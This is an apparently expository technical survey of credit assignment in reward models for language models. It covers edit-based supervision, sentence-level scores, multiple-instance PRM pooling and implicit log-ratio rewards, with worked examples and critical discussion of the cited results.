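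Averaging works better when the training data include information about where two responses differ. In *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had the language model Claude 2 make minimal edits to each rejected response and treated the edited version as the preferred one. In their example, an answer about the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust lists iron, and the edit replaces it with aluminium. If the two versions are the same length and the unchanged words keep their scores, those words cancel in the loss and the training signal comes only from the edit. This data set contains more than outcome labels, since each edit roughly locates the fault.

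The scores of shared tokens cancel only approximately. If the original has 100 tokens, the edited version has 110, and they share 80 tokens that each score 1, the shared text contributes 0.80 to the original's mean but only 0.73 to the edited version's, which puts the edited version at a disadvantage even though it is the better response. In a left-to-right model, the score of an unchanged word can also change when an earlier word does. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their way of allocating reward works.

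### Sentence scores with learned weights

The hidden state at the end of a sentence reflects everything up to that point, so a score computed from it describes the whole prefix. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores sentence $i$ as the difference $g_i - g_{i-1}$, where $g_i$ is the scoring layer's output after sentence $i$.

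Adding up these differences with equal weights leaves only $g_n - g_0$ for a response of $n$ sentences. The term $g_0$ depends on the prompt alone and cancels when the loss compares two responses, so the result is an ordinary response-level model whose intermediate outputs get no training. Qiu and colleagues avoid this with learned weights. An attention layer compares the full response with each prefix, and a softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights $w_i$. The idea is to give a sentence more weight when the text up to that point is closer in meaning to the full response. Rearranging the weighted sum shows how each running score enters the prediction:

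$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(g_i - g_{i-1}) = w_n g_n - w_1 g_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(w_i - w_{i+1})\,g_i$$

If three sentences have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the coefficients on $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ are −0.1, −0.2 and +0.5. Training on a preferred response then lowers the running score after the first two sentences and raises it after the third, which moves credit to the last sentence. Weights based on similarity to the full response will probably often rise like this, because later prefixes contain more of the response.

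On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, the sentence-level model beat a response-level one by 2.7% on average and by more than 4% on reasoning. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, a variant that averaged the raw outputs at the sentence ends did worse than the response-level model. RewardBench tests the pooled prediction, though, and many different sets of sentence scores can produce a good one. The researchers show one example of the sentence scores themselves, in which the model gives high scores to two pieces of advice for a struggling student and a low score to a complaint that school is dull.

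### A solution as a bag of prefixes

Sums and weighted sums fit mathematical solutions poorly, because nineteen valid steps do not make up for one wrong one. Jia, Fang and colleagues instead assume that a solution is right exactly when all its steps are right. They treat training a PRM as multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of instances, called bags. In medical imaging, for example, a label may record that a slide contains diseased tissue without giving the location. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive exactly when at least one of its instances is.

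Here each solution is a bag, each of its prefixes is an instance, and "positive" means "contains an error". Labelling prefixes avoids having to decide whether a step after a mistake can itself be correct. Gadetsky and colleagues record only the position of the first error for the same reason. If the first error in a four-step solution is at step 3, the prefix labels are 0, 0, 1, 1. The solution's label is the maximum of its prefix labels.

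After each step $t$, the network uses the hidden state at the blank line following the step to compute $p_t$, the probability that the prefix ending at that step contains an error. A pooling function combines the step probabilities into $\hat p$, the probability that the solution is wrong. The loss is $-\log \hat p$ if the final answer is wrong and $-\log(1-\hat p)$ if it is right.

### Collapse to the last prefix

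Maximum pooling implements the assumption literally, so Jia, Fang and colleagues tried it first. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Math-Shepherd, a collection of 445,000 solutions, using only the final-answer labels. Its score for locating first errors rose early in training and then collapsed. On 1,024 wrong solutions, the trained model's average predicted error probability stayed near zero at every early position and jumped at the last step, which means the intended PRM had become an ORM.

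This happens because prefixes are nested. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so its label always equals the solution's label, and a network can bring the loss to zero by classifying only that prefix. Once the last prefix has the highest error probability in wrong solutions, it receives all of their gradient. An earlier prefix is then trained directly only when it has the highest error probability in a right solution, and the gradient lowers that probability. In ordinary multiple-instance problems, the instances are more independent, and no particular instance is certain to have the same label as the whole set.

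Learned attention can fail the same way. In attention pooling, a separate layer assigns a weight to each hidden state, and the network scores their weighted average. If all the weight goes to the last hidden state, the model is an outcome reward model (ORM). The loss does not penalize this because the weights need not be related to the error probabilities. The sentence-level model of Qiu and colleagues could also fail this way by putting all its weight on the last sentence and keeping the running score constant until then.

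### Softmax-weighted pooling

The remedy of Jia, Fang and colleagues is to compute the weights from the error probabilities themselves:

$$\hat p = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Prefixes with higher error probabilities get more weight, but every prefix gets some. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how unequal the weights are. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the prediction approaches the maximum error probability, and as $\alpha$ grows, it approaches the mean. The table shows this for four prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95.

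| Pooling | Weights on the four prefixes | Prediction $\hat p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.15, 0.17, 0.33, 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.43, 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.95 |

Each entry below is the loss for one possible labelling of a wrong solution whose first error is at step 3. Comparing them makes the effect on training easier to see.

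| Predicted labels | Mean | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 (true) | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 (last prefix only) | 1.39 | 0.74 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (every prefix) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum gives the true labels and the collapsed ones the same loss. Both softmax-weighted versions give the true labels a lower loss, by a margin that shrinks as the temperature falls. But flagging every prefix, including the two valid ones, gives the lowest loss. Only correct solutions that begin the same way can prevent this, because flagging the valid prefixes in those solutions raises the loss.

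How many such solutions are needed depends on the temperature. At temperature 1, flagging a valid two-step opening has a lower total loss than the true labels once the opening leads to more than 4.2 wrong solutions for every right one. At temperature 0.2 the ratio has to exceed about 746. (Both figures assume that all solutions have four steps.)

### The consistency theorem

Jia, Fang and colleagues prove that, if the temperature is low enough, the true prefix labels are the unique minimiser of the expected loss, apart from prefixes that occur with probability zero. A companion theorem shows that any sequence of classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum also converges to the true labels. Their proof assumes a constant $M$ such that, for every set $S$ of valid prefixes that occurs with positive probability,

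$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the solution is wrong and contains a prefix in } S)}{\Pr(\text{the solution is right and contains a prefix in } S)} \le M.$$

The proof improves any other classifier with two changes. Raising the error probability of an erroneous prefix to 1 always helps, because such prefixes occur only in wrong solutions, where the change increases $\hat p$. Lowering the error probability of a valid prefix to 0 helps a lot in right solutions and can hurt slightly in wrong ones, but the bound $M$ guarantees enough right solutions for the gain to exceed the loss.

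Restating the assumption in terms of prefix value shows that it is demanding, although the researchers call it mild. If a valid prefix has value $V$ under the policy that wrote the solutions, its ratio of wrong to right solutions is $(1-V)/V$. Keeping this ratio at or below $M$ requires every valid prefix to have a value of at least $1/(1+M)$. A valid first step on a problem that the policy solves one time in ten may need an $M$ of at least 9. If the policy never solves the problem, no finite $M$ is large enough. The assumption therefore rules out the ambiguous case in the two-token example, where B might have been a valid opening with no valid continuation.

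The requirement that the temperature be "low enough" is also restrictive. The proof requires a temperature $\alpha < 1/(2(u+1))$, where $u$ solves $ue^u = (N-1)/e$ and $N$ is the largest number of steps in a solution, so $\alpha$ must always be below 0.5. The proof also has a condition involving $M$. With $M = 9$, the two conditions together allow temperatures up to about 0.17 for four-step solutions and about 0.08 for twenty-step ones. These conditions are sufficient, and higher temperatures could still work in particular cases, but the main experiments used a temperature of 1, which the theorem does not cover.

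Training also departs from the theorem in how it computes gradients. The full derivative of the prediction is

$$\frac{\partial \hat p}{\partial p_t} = w_t\left(1 + \frac{p_t - \hat p}{\alpha}\right).$$

For the probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95 at temperature 0.2, the derivatives of the combined prediction are −0.02, −0.03, +0.40 and +0.65. If the solution is wrong, training therefore lowers the two low probabilities further. This helps if those prefixes are valid, but it reinforces the network's mistake if the network has missed an early error. Jia, Fang and colleagues therefore treat the weights as constants when computing gradients, so that each prefix's derivative is its weight. This raised their average F1 on ProcessBench by 1.85 points in a controlled comparison.

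The drawback is that a wrong solution now raises the error probabilities of all its prefixes, including the valid ones. Suppose, in the four-step example at temperature 1, that a valid opening leads to two wrong solutions for every right one. The true labels still have a lower loss than labels that flag the opening, but the simplified gradient starts to raise the opening's error probabilities. The researchers note that their theorems describe the minimum of the loss and do not show that training reaches it.

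### Temperature on easy and hard problems

As Jia, Fang and colleagues raised the temperature, F1 fell on GSM8K and rose on the two olympiad-level parts of ProcessBench. They attribute this to the number of errors. A higher temperature spreads credit more evenly over a wrong solution, so the model flags more of the solution's prefixes. It then catches more real errors, which helps on hard problems, but also raises more false alarms, which hurts on easy ones. The detailed results fit this explanation. At temperature 1, their 7-billion-parameter model passed 84.6% of the flawless Omni-MATH solutions but located only 11.3% of the errors, so flagging more prefixes could help considerably.

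Researchers cannot choose the best temperature from outcome labels alone, because held-out final answers do not show how well a model locates errors. The researchers tried twenty values from 0.1 to 2.0 and kept the one with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has human step labels. So although training uses no step labels, they used some to choose the method's most important setting. The best temperature also does not transfer well between data sets. It was 1.0 on Math-Shepherd. On solutions from PRM800K, where this pooling beat the alternatives, it was 0.2 among the values they tried. For MMLU-Pro-CoT, which covers 14 subjects including law and physics, they selected 0.03.

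### Right answers reached by wrong steps

The weakest-link assumption fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer, which is common on olympiad-level problems. The outcome label then treats every prefix as free of errors, so training lowers the predicted error probability even for prefixes that contain a mistake.

To test how much this matters, Jia, Fang and colleagues took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, half of them with errors, and labelled each one "correct" or "incorrect" based on whether human annotators had marked an error in any step. They then replaced some of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the "correct" label. With 20% replaced, average F1 fell from 64.3 to 62.0.

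That is a small loss, but real label noise is likely to be harder to handle. Most wrong-step solutions in PRM800K reach a wrong answer, so the replacements probably contained ordinary, damaging errors, which the network could still learn to recognise from the many other solutions with correct labels. Solutions that reach the right answer despite a mistake contain particular kinds of mistake, such as an unjustified claim that happens to be true. If almost every solution with such a mistake is labelled "right", more data will only make the network more likely to treat the mistake as correct.

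The loss function instead trains the model to flag a step only when enough of the continuations from it fail. Suppose step 3 of a four-step solution contains an error, but the policy's continuations from there sometimes reach the right answer. Flagging the third prefix reduces the loss on the wrong solutions and increases it on the right ones. If the predictions are all 0 or 1, then at temperature 1 flagging lowers the total loss only when there are more than 1.5 wrong solutions for every right one, which means a prefix value below 0.40. At temperature 0.2, the ratio must exceed about 295 to 1, which means a prefix value below 0.0034.

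Weakest-link pooling trained on final answers therefore flags prefixes from which the policy rarely reaches a right answer, and the temperature determines how low the success rate must be for a prefix to be flagged. These flags match step correctness when the policy almost never recovers from an error and often succeeds from a valid prefix. Jia, Fang and colleagues criticise labels based on resampling because they make a step's score depend on what comes after it. Their own labels also depend partly on later steps, although they avoid the extra computation of resampling.

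### Solutions that correct themselves

Self-correction is the clearest violation of the assumption. In the pen problem, step 3 repairs the error in step 2 and the answer is right. A prefix that contains an error is supposed to stay erroneous however it continues, so the prefix labels should be 0, 1, 1, 1 and the solution should count as wrong, but the outcome label marks it as right. Since the prefix value after the error is 0.60, the loss would be lower at either temperature if the error were left unflagged.

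In an appendix, Jia, Fang and colleagues reply that one should judge only the reasoning that has not been retracted. They represent it as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with arrows to each conclusion from the nodes that support it. A normal step adds nodes, and a correction also deletes some. After each step, one writes out the current graph as a solution without backtracking, and the PRM estimates the probability that this solution contains an error. If the probability rises, the step introduced an error, and if it falls, the step repaired one. On the pen problem, the probability should rise at step 2, when 37 enters the graph, and fall at step 3, when 39 replaces it.

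This definition is sensible, and it separates the two steps better than prefix labels do. But the researchers present it only as a conceptual extension that could work in principle. It requires a way to recognise a retraction and identify every conclusion that depended on the retracted claim, which may be nearly as hard as finding the error. A solution may also drop a wrong result without announcing it. The proposal concerns how to apply a PRM already trained on solutions without backtracking. To train on self-correcting solutions, a developer would first have to rewrite them in the same way, or the model would keep learning from the outcome labels that repaired errors are harmless.

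*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem more directly in resampled step labels. It uses a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrects an earlier step. A continuation that does so counts as a failure for the corrected step, even though its final answer is right. The same check could relabel the pen solution as flawed before weakest-link training. That would restore the assumption for corrections that the model detects, but the training labels would then include another model's judgement of individual steps.

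## Rewards read from the log-likelihood ratio of two language models

Pooling methods add a scoring layer to a language model. Another family of methods uses the next-token probabilities that the model already computes, and compares them with those of a second, fixed model. Researchers call the fixed one the reference model, and it is usually a copy of the trained model from before training. The implicit reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

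$$r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is a positive scale. The second form holds because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Each term in the sum is one token's reward. With $\beta = 1$, the reward is about 0.69 for a token whose probability doubled in training and about $-0.69$ for one whose probability halved.

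### From a regularised objective to a log-ratio

The formula comes from a standard objective in reinforcement learning for language models. A policy that only maximises a learned reward can drift towards strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

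The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses from $\pi$. It is 0 if the two models agree and positive otherwise. The policy that maximises this objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$, and substitute it into the objective. The result is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

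So the optimal policy determines the reward it optimises, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This is why direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model.

### Why each token's log-ratio is an advantage

The original derivation of DPO treats the whole response as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated it token by token. Define the soft value of a prefix $s$ as

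$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{R/\beta}\,\big|\,s\big]$$

where the average runs over the reference model's continuations of $s$. This is the best regularised return available from that prefix, with the penalty included. A finished response has a soft value of $R$, and the prompt alone has a soft value of $\beta\log Z(x)$.

Under the optimal policy, the probability of a next token is the weight of all responses that continue with that token, divided by the weight of all responses that continue from the current prefix. Each response's weight is its reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Writing $s'$ for the prefix after token $a$, this gives

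$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

The right-hand side has the form of an advantage. It differs from the change in prefix value because it uses soft values instead of ordinary expected rewards, and these values belong to the optimal regularised policy, not the policy that wrote the response. Rafailov and colleagues also allow rewards before the last token, in which case the log-ratio equals the token's reward plus a change in the potential $V^*$. The shaping theorem then implies that the log-ratios, used as token rewards, have the same optimal policies as the original rewards.

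In the two-token example, where only AA is correct, let the reference model write A or B with equal probability. With a reward of 1 for AA and a scale of 1, the soft values on the way to AA are

$$V^*_0 = \log\frac{e+3}{4} = 0.357, \qquad V^*_1 = \log\frac{e+1}{2} = 0.620, \qquad V^*_2 = 1$$

The two tokens therefore receive rewards of 0.263 and 0.380. The table compares this split with the change in prefix value and with the log-ratio at a much smaller scale.

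| Response | Change in prefix value | Log-ratio, scale 1 | Log-ratio, scale 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | +0.25, +0.50 | +0.263, +0.380 | +0.035, +0.035 |
| AB | +0.25, −0.50 | +0.263, −0.620 | +0.035, −0.965 |
| BA or BB | −0.25, 0 | −0.357, 0 | −0.931, 0 |

As the scale grows, the soft value approaches the ordinary average reward and the credits approach the first column. As it shrinks, the soft value approaches the best reward still reachable, so good tokens get almost no credit and a token that makes success impossible gets a penalty close to the full reward. But a small scale also gives poor positions high soft values, which can hide serious errors. With a scale of 0.05, a prefix from which the reference model succeeds one time in a hundred has a soft value of 0.77. A mistake that cuts the chance of success from 50% to 1% would lower the soft value by only 0.20.

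### How much ambiguity the log-ratio removes

Fitting a sum of free token scores leaves one number undetermined for each unfinished prefix. A log-ratio removes that freedom. Both models' next-token probabilities must sum to 1, so the credits $c(a)$ of the possible next tokens must satisfy

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{c(a)/\beta} = 1$$

at every unfinished prefix, which is one equation for each undetermined number. In the example, the opening credits of 0.263 and −0.357 give 0.650 + 0.350 = 1. The changes in prefix value, +0.25 and −0.25, give 1.03, so no pair of language models could produce them at this scale. If the total reward of every response were known, only one division would remain.

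Real data cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, so the ambiguity returns. If the data contain only AA, with the correct total of 0.643, any model that gives AA a probability of 0.475 fits. One such model gives the first A a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.50, which assigns the whole reward to the first token. Another reverses the two probabilities and assigns the whole reward to the second token. The two models differ only in the probabilities they give to responses missing from the data.

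### The preference and cross-entropy losses

To train on preferences, a developer puts the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss is the DPO loss, so any model trained with DPO also provides token rewards.

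A reward of 1 for AA corresponds to a judge who prefers it to a wrong response 73% of the time. If the labels were based on correctness, AA would win every comparison. The loss would keep falling as the model moved towards always writing AA, and at a scale of 1 its two credits would approach 0.693 each. The division of credit therefore depends on the scale, how consistent the labels are, and when training stops.

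*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to responses labeled only as right or wrong. It used the implicit reward in the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary ORM, with $\sigma(r_\theta(x,y))$ as the predicted probability of a right answer.

This loss needs no pairs, which helps when the sampled solutions to a problem are all right or all wrong. But because it handles one response at a time, the prompt-dependent term does not cancel. The loss omits that term, so the implicit reward must serve as the log-odds that the answer is right.

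That conflicts with the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. For any prompt, the average of $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses is exactly 1. If the reference model solves the problem with probability $V$, the average over its correct responses can be at most $1/V$, which caps their average reward at $\beta\log(1/V)$. Yuan and colleagues use $\beta = 0.05$. On a problem the reference model solves half the time, the cap is 0.035, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.51. On a problem it solves 1% of the time, the cap corresponds to only 0.56.

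Training can still give high rewards to the particular correct solutions in the data, because each is a tiny share of what the reference model might write, but it cannot extend those rewards to correct solutions in general. Training can lower the rewards of wrong solutions much further, so the model may still rank answers well. A missing constant would shift the rewards of all answers to one prompt equally, so its absence does not change their ranking. But it does affect training, and it makes the usual cut-off of 0.5 meaningless as a test of whether a solution is right.

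### The proposition of Yuan and colleagues

The case for using these models as PRMs rests on an identity. Let $q_t$ be the sum of the first $t$ token rewards, so that $q_t = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\big)$ with the prompt omitted. The proposition is that

$$q_t = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]$$

The original proof proceeds by induction over tokens. A direct proof sums over all continuations $u$ of the prefix:

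$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}\,\big|\,y_{\le t}\big]
&= \sum_u \pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})\,\pi_\theta(u\mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u\mid y_{\le t})}\\
&= \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}\sum_u \pi_\theta(u\mid y_{\le t})\\
&= \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}
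\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses only the fact that the probabilities of all continuations sum to 1. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $q_t$. The running log-ratio is thus a soft value, computed from the model's own reward without resampling. Yuan and colleagues define a step's reward as the change in $q$ over that step.

The proof assumes nothing about labels, a loss or training, so the identity holds for any two language models, provided that the reference model gives some probability to everything the other can write. Suppose a badly trained model opens with B 80% of the time in the two-token example and then chooses at random. At a scale of 1, an opening B gets a reward of +0.470 and an opening A gets −0.916, so every response that starts with B outranks AA. The identity still holds exactly, but the running sum correctly predicts a reward that is wrong. Rafailov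 and colleagues make the same point by showing that any language model is the optimal regularised policy for some reward. Whether this reward matches the true outcome depends on the training data and on how well the model generalises from them.

In a second proposition, Yuan and colleagues prove that $q_t$ lies between the mean and the maximum of $r_\theta$ over continuations. They compare these bounds with two ways of labelling a step by resampling. The fraction of continuations that succeed, they say, tends to underestimate the step's value, and whether any continuation succeeds overestimates it. They argue that $q_t$ could therefore be more accurate than either. But both bounds are computed from the model's own reward, while resampled labels come from checking real answers, so the bounds don't make $q_t$ accurate if that reward is wrong.

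They add that $q_t$ approaches the mean as $\beta$ grows and the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks. This holds only if the reward stays fixed as $\beta$ changes. If the two models are fixed instead, doubling $\beta$ doubles the reward, and with it the mean, the maximum and $q_t$.

### Best-of-64 results and cost

Yuan and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems. They labelled every solution by its final answer, then trained implicit reward models from the same Llama model with four losses: DPO, cross-entropy, and two others from preference learning, KTO and NCA. They tested the reward models by best-of-N selection on 500 problems from MATH, with solutions from three models. They scored each solution by its lowest step reward.

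As baselines, they rebuilt two methods on the same problems and solutions. Math-Shepherd labels steps by resampling, and AutoPSV trains a model on outcomes, then uses its predictions to label steps. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with N = 64. The last row uses the log-likelihood of the original Llama model, with no reward training and no reference model.

| Method for choosing the solution | Mistral-7B solutions | Llama-3.1-8B solutions | Llama-3.1-70B solutions |
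|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Implicit reward, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| Implicit reward, NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 |
| Implicit reward, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Implicit reward, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 |
| Math-Shepherd, rebuilt | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 |
| AutoPSV, rebuilt | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 |
| Log-likelihood of the original Llama model | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |

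The DPO version beats the rebuilt Math-Shepherd on all three sets of solutions, by 3.2 points on average. The cross-entropy version roughly matches Math-Shepherd (49.4 against 49.5), and KTO does worse. With 500 problems, the standard error of a single accuracy near 50% is about 2.2 points, so small gaps in the table could be due to chance. The preference loss cancels the prompt-dependent constant, which may have helped the DPO version, but the losses also differ in other ways.

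Cross-entropy does better in other settings. It improved all three generators even when the data contained one solution per problem. It was also the most effective of the four losses when the researchers combined reward scores with majority voting by adding up the scores of all solutions that reached the same answer.

The methods differ much more in computation than in accuracy. With ten steps per solution and eight continuations per step, Math-Shepherd needs 80 extra solutions to label one. Yuan and colleagues found that collecting data and training took up to 38.8 times as much computation for Math-Shepherd as for the cross-entropy version. (They describe this in their abstract as "less than 1/38 of the training data", although the comparison measures computation.) The cross-entropy version loses some of this advantage in use, because it needs two language models to score a solution. Generating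 and scoring the solutions for best-of-N took 50% longer than with an ordinary PRM when Mistral generated them, and 10% longer when the 70-billion-parameter model did.

### Extra step labels brought no gain

Yuan and colleagues also gave the DPO version a second round of training on step labels from their rebuilt Math-Shepherd. Averaged over the three generators and N = 4, 16 and 64, accuracy was 50.1% with the extra labels and 50.4% without. They took this as further support for training a PRM without step labels, but warned against concluding that such labels are useless. Resampled labels are noisy, and a better training method might make use of them.

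Another reason for caution is that the second-stage loss, as printed, multiplies each label by the absolute value of the step's reward. If a correct step has a negative reward, minimising that loss would push the reward further down. This may be a misprint, since the text describes raising the rewards of positive steps. Either way, the labels came from resampling and the test ranked complete solutions, so the result provides little evidence about whether human step labels would help a model locate errors.

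### Do the step rewards measure credit?

Best-of-N does not show that the individual step rewards are right. When the researchers dropped the reference model while scoring with the DPO version, accuracy hardly changed. For N = 64 it was 27.8%, 57.6% and 73.2% on the three sets of solutions, in the same order as in the table. Yuan and colleagues point out that their identity also holds for a uniform reference model, one that gives every token the same probability. But the soft value would then average over continuations made of random tokens, so it would not measure how promising a line of reasoning is. A uniform reference also adds a constant for each token, and these constants cancel only when the steps being compared have equal length. If a score ranks solutions equally well with and without the reference model that lets it be interpreted as an advantage, good rankings are weak evidence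 for that interpretation.

Three of the four trained reward models were no better than the original Llama model at solving problems directly. The original solved 45.2% of the test problems, the DPO version 25.8% and the cross-entropy version 28.6%. Only the KTO version improved, to 46.6%, although it was the worst of the four at choosing solutions.

In theory, each trained model is the optimal regularised policy for its own implicit reward. If that reward ranked every correct solution to a problem above every wrong one, the model would solve the problem at least as often as the reference model does. The fall in accuracy therefore implies that some wrong responses have very high implicit rewards. For the DPO version, assuming plain sampling from both models, $e^{r_\theta/\beta}$ averages 0.57 over the reference model's correct responses and 1.35 over its wrong ones. $q_t$ computes this same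 kind of exponential average. A few rare, overrated responses can dominate it without often appearing among 64 samples, so a model may rank typical solutions well and still have misleading prefix values.

The main direct evidence for credit assignment in the original theory is an illustrative example. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at the two errors. The researchers call this a qualitative observation that warrants a larger study. The test does not show whether the model had recognised a contradiction with the post or had learned that such words are rare in good summaries. Replacing the original words with unusual but accurate ones would help distinguish these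 explanations.

Their theory also shows that zero is a poor threshold for finding errors, because ordinary text receives slightly negative rewards on average even if nothing is wrong with it. Over tokens drawn from the reference model, the average log-ratio is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is negative wherever the two models differ. In the two-token example, the credits for the first token average −0.047.

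### Weak generalisation to new data

Several groups have compared implicit rewards with those of explicit reward models, which use a linear layer on the last hidden state. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds from the same three language models, on one preference data set at a time. They measured accuracy as how often a model gave the preferred response the higher score. On held-out data from the same source, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On five other data sets it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

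Data sets differ in prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. In one experiment, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries. In the other, they kept the prompts and replaced the responses with another language model's. The implicit reward did worse in both cases. The second change matters more for reinforcement learning, because a policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data as the policy improves.

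They then used both reward models in repeated rounds of DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses and a reward model labels them. Over two rounds, the policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit rewards and to 11.1% with implicit ones. They tested chat, instruction following and summarization, and left reasoning and code for later work.

### Reliance on particular words

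An explanation for the gap comes from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They examined how one training update changes the reward of a response outside the training data, under the simplifying assumption that hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}}\rangle$$

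where each $h$ is the hidden state at the end of a response. A new response gains reward if its hidden state is more aligned with the chosen response's than with the rejected one's. Since hidden states reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer should gain too.

For an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the responses contain the same tokens, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". An update that raises the raw score of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1 reduces the log-probability of "Sure" by about 0.04, although "Sure" means the same as "Yes". The log-probability of "Nope" falls by the same amount, so the update doesn't teach the model whether "Sure" or "Nope" is better.

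Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for one-token responses with fixed hidden states. An implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training continues. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states separate good answers from bad ones.

They then trained all the parameters of four small language models to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%. That is far below chance, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the paraphrases of the wrong answers.

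A larger experiment used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the chat setting, the researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a data set of rated chat responses, and shifted the wording of the test responses by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French and Spanish. In the mathematics setting, they trained on RewardMATH, a collection of solutions, and treated another collection as test data with shifted wording.

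| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Different wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

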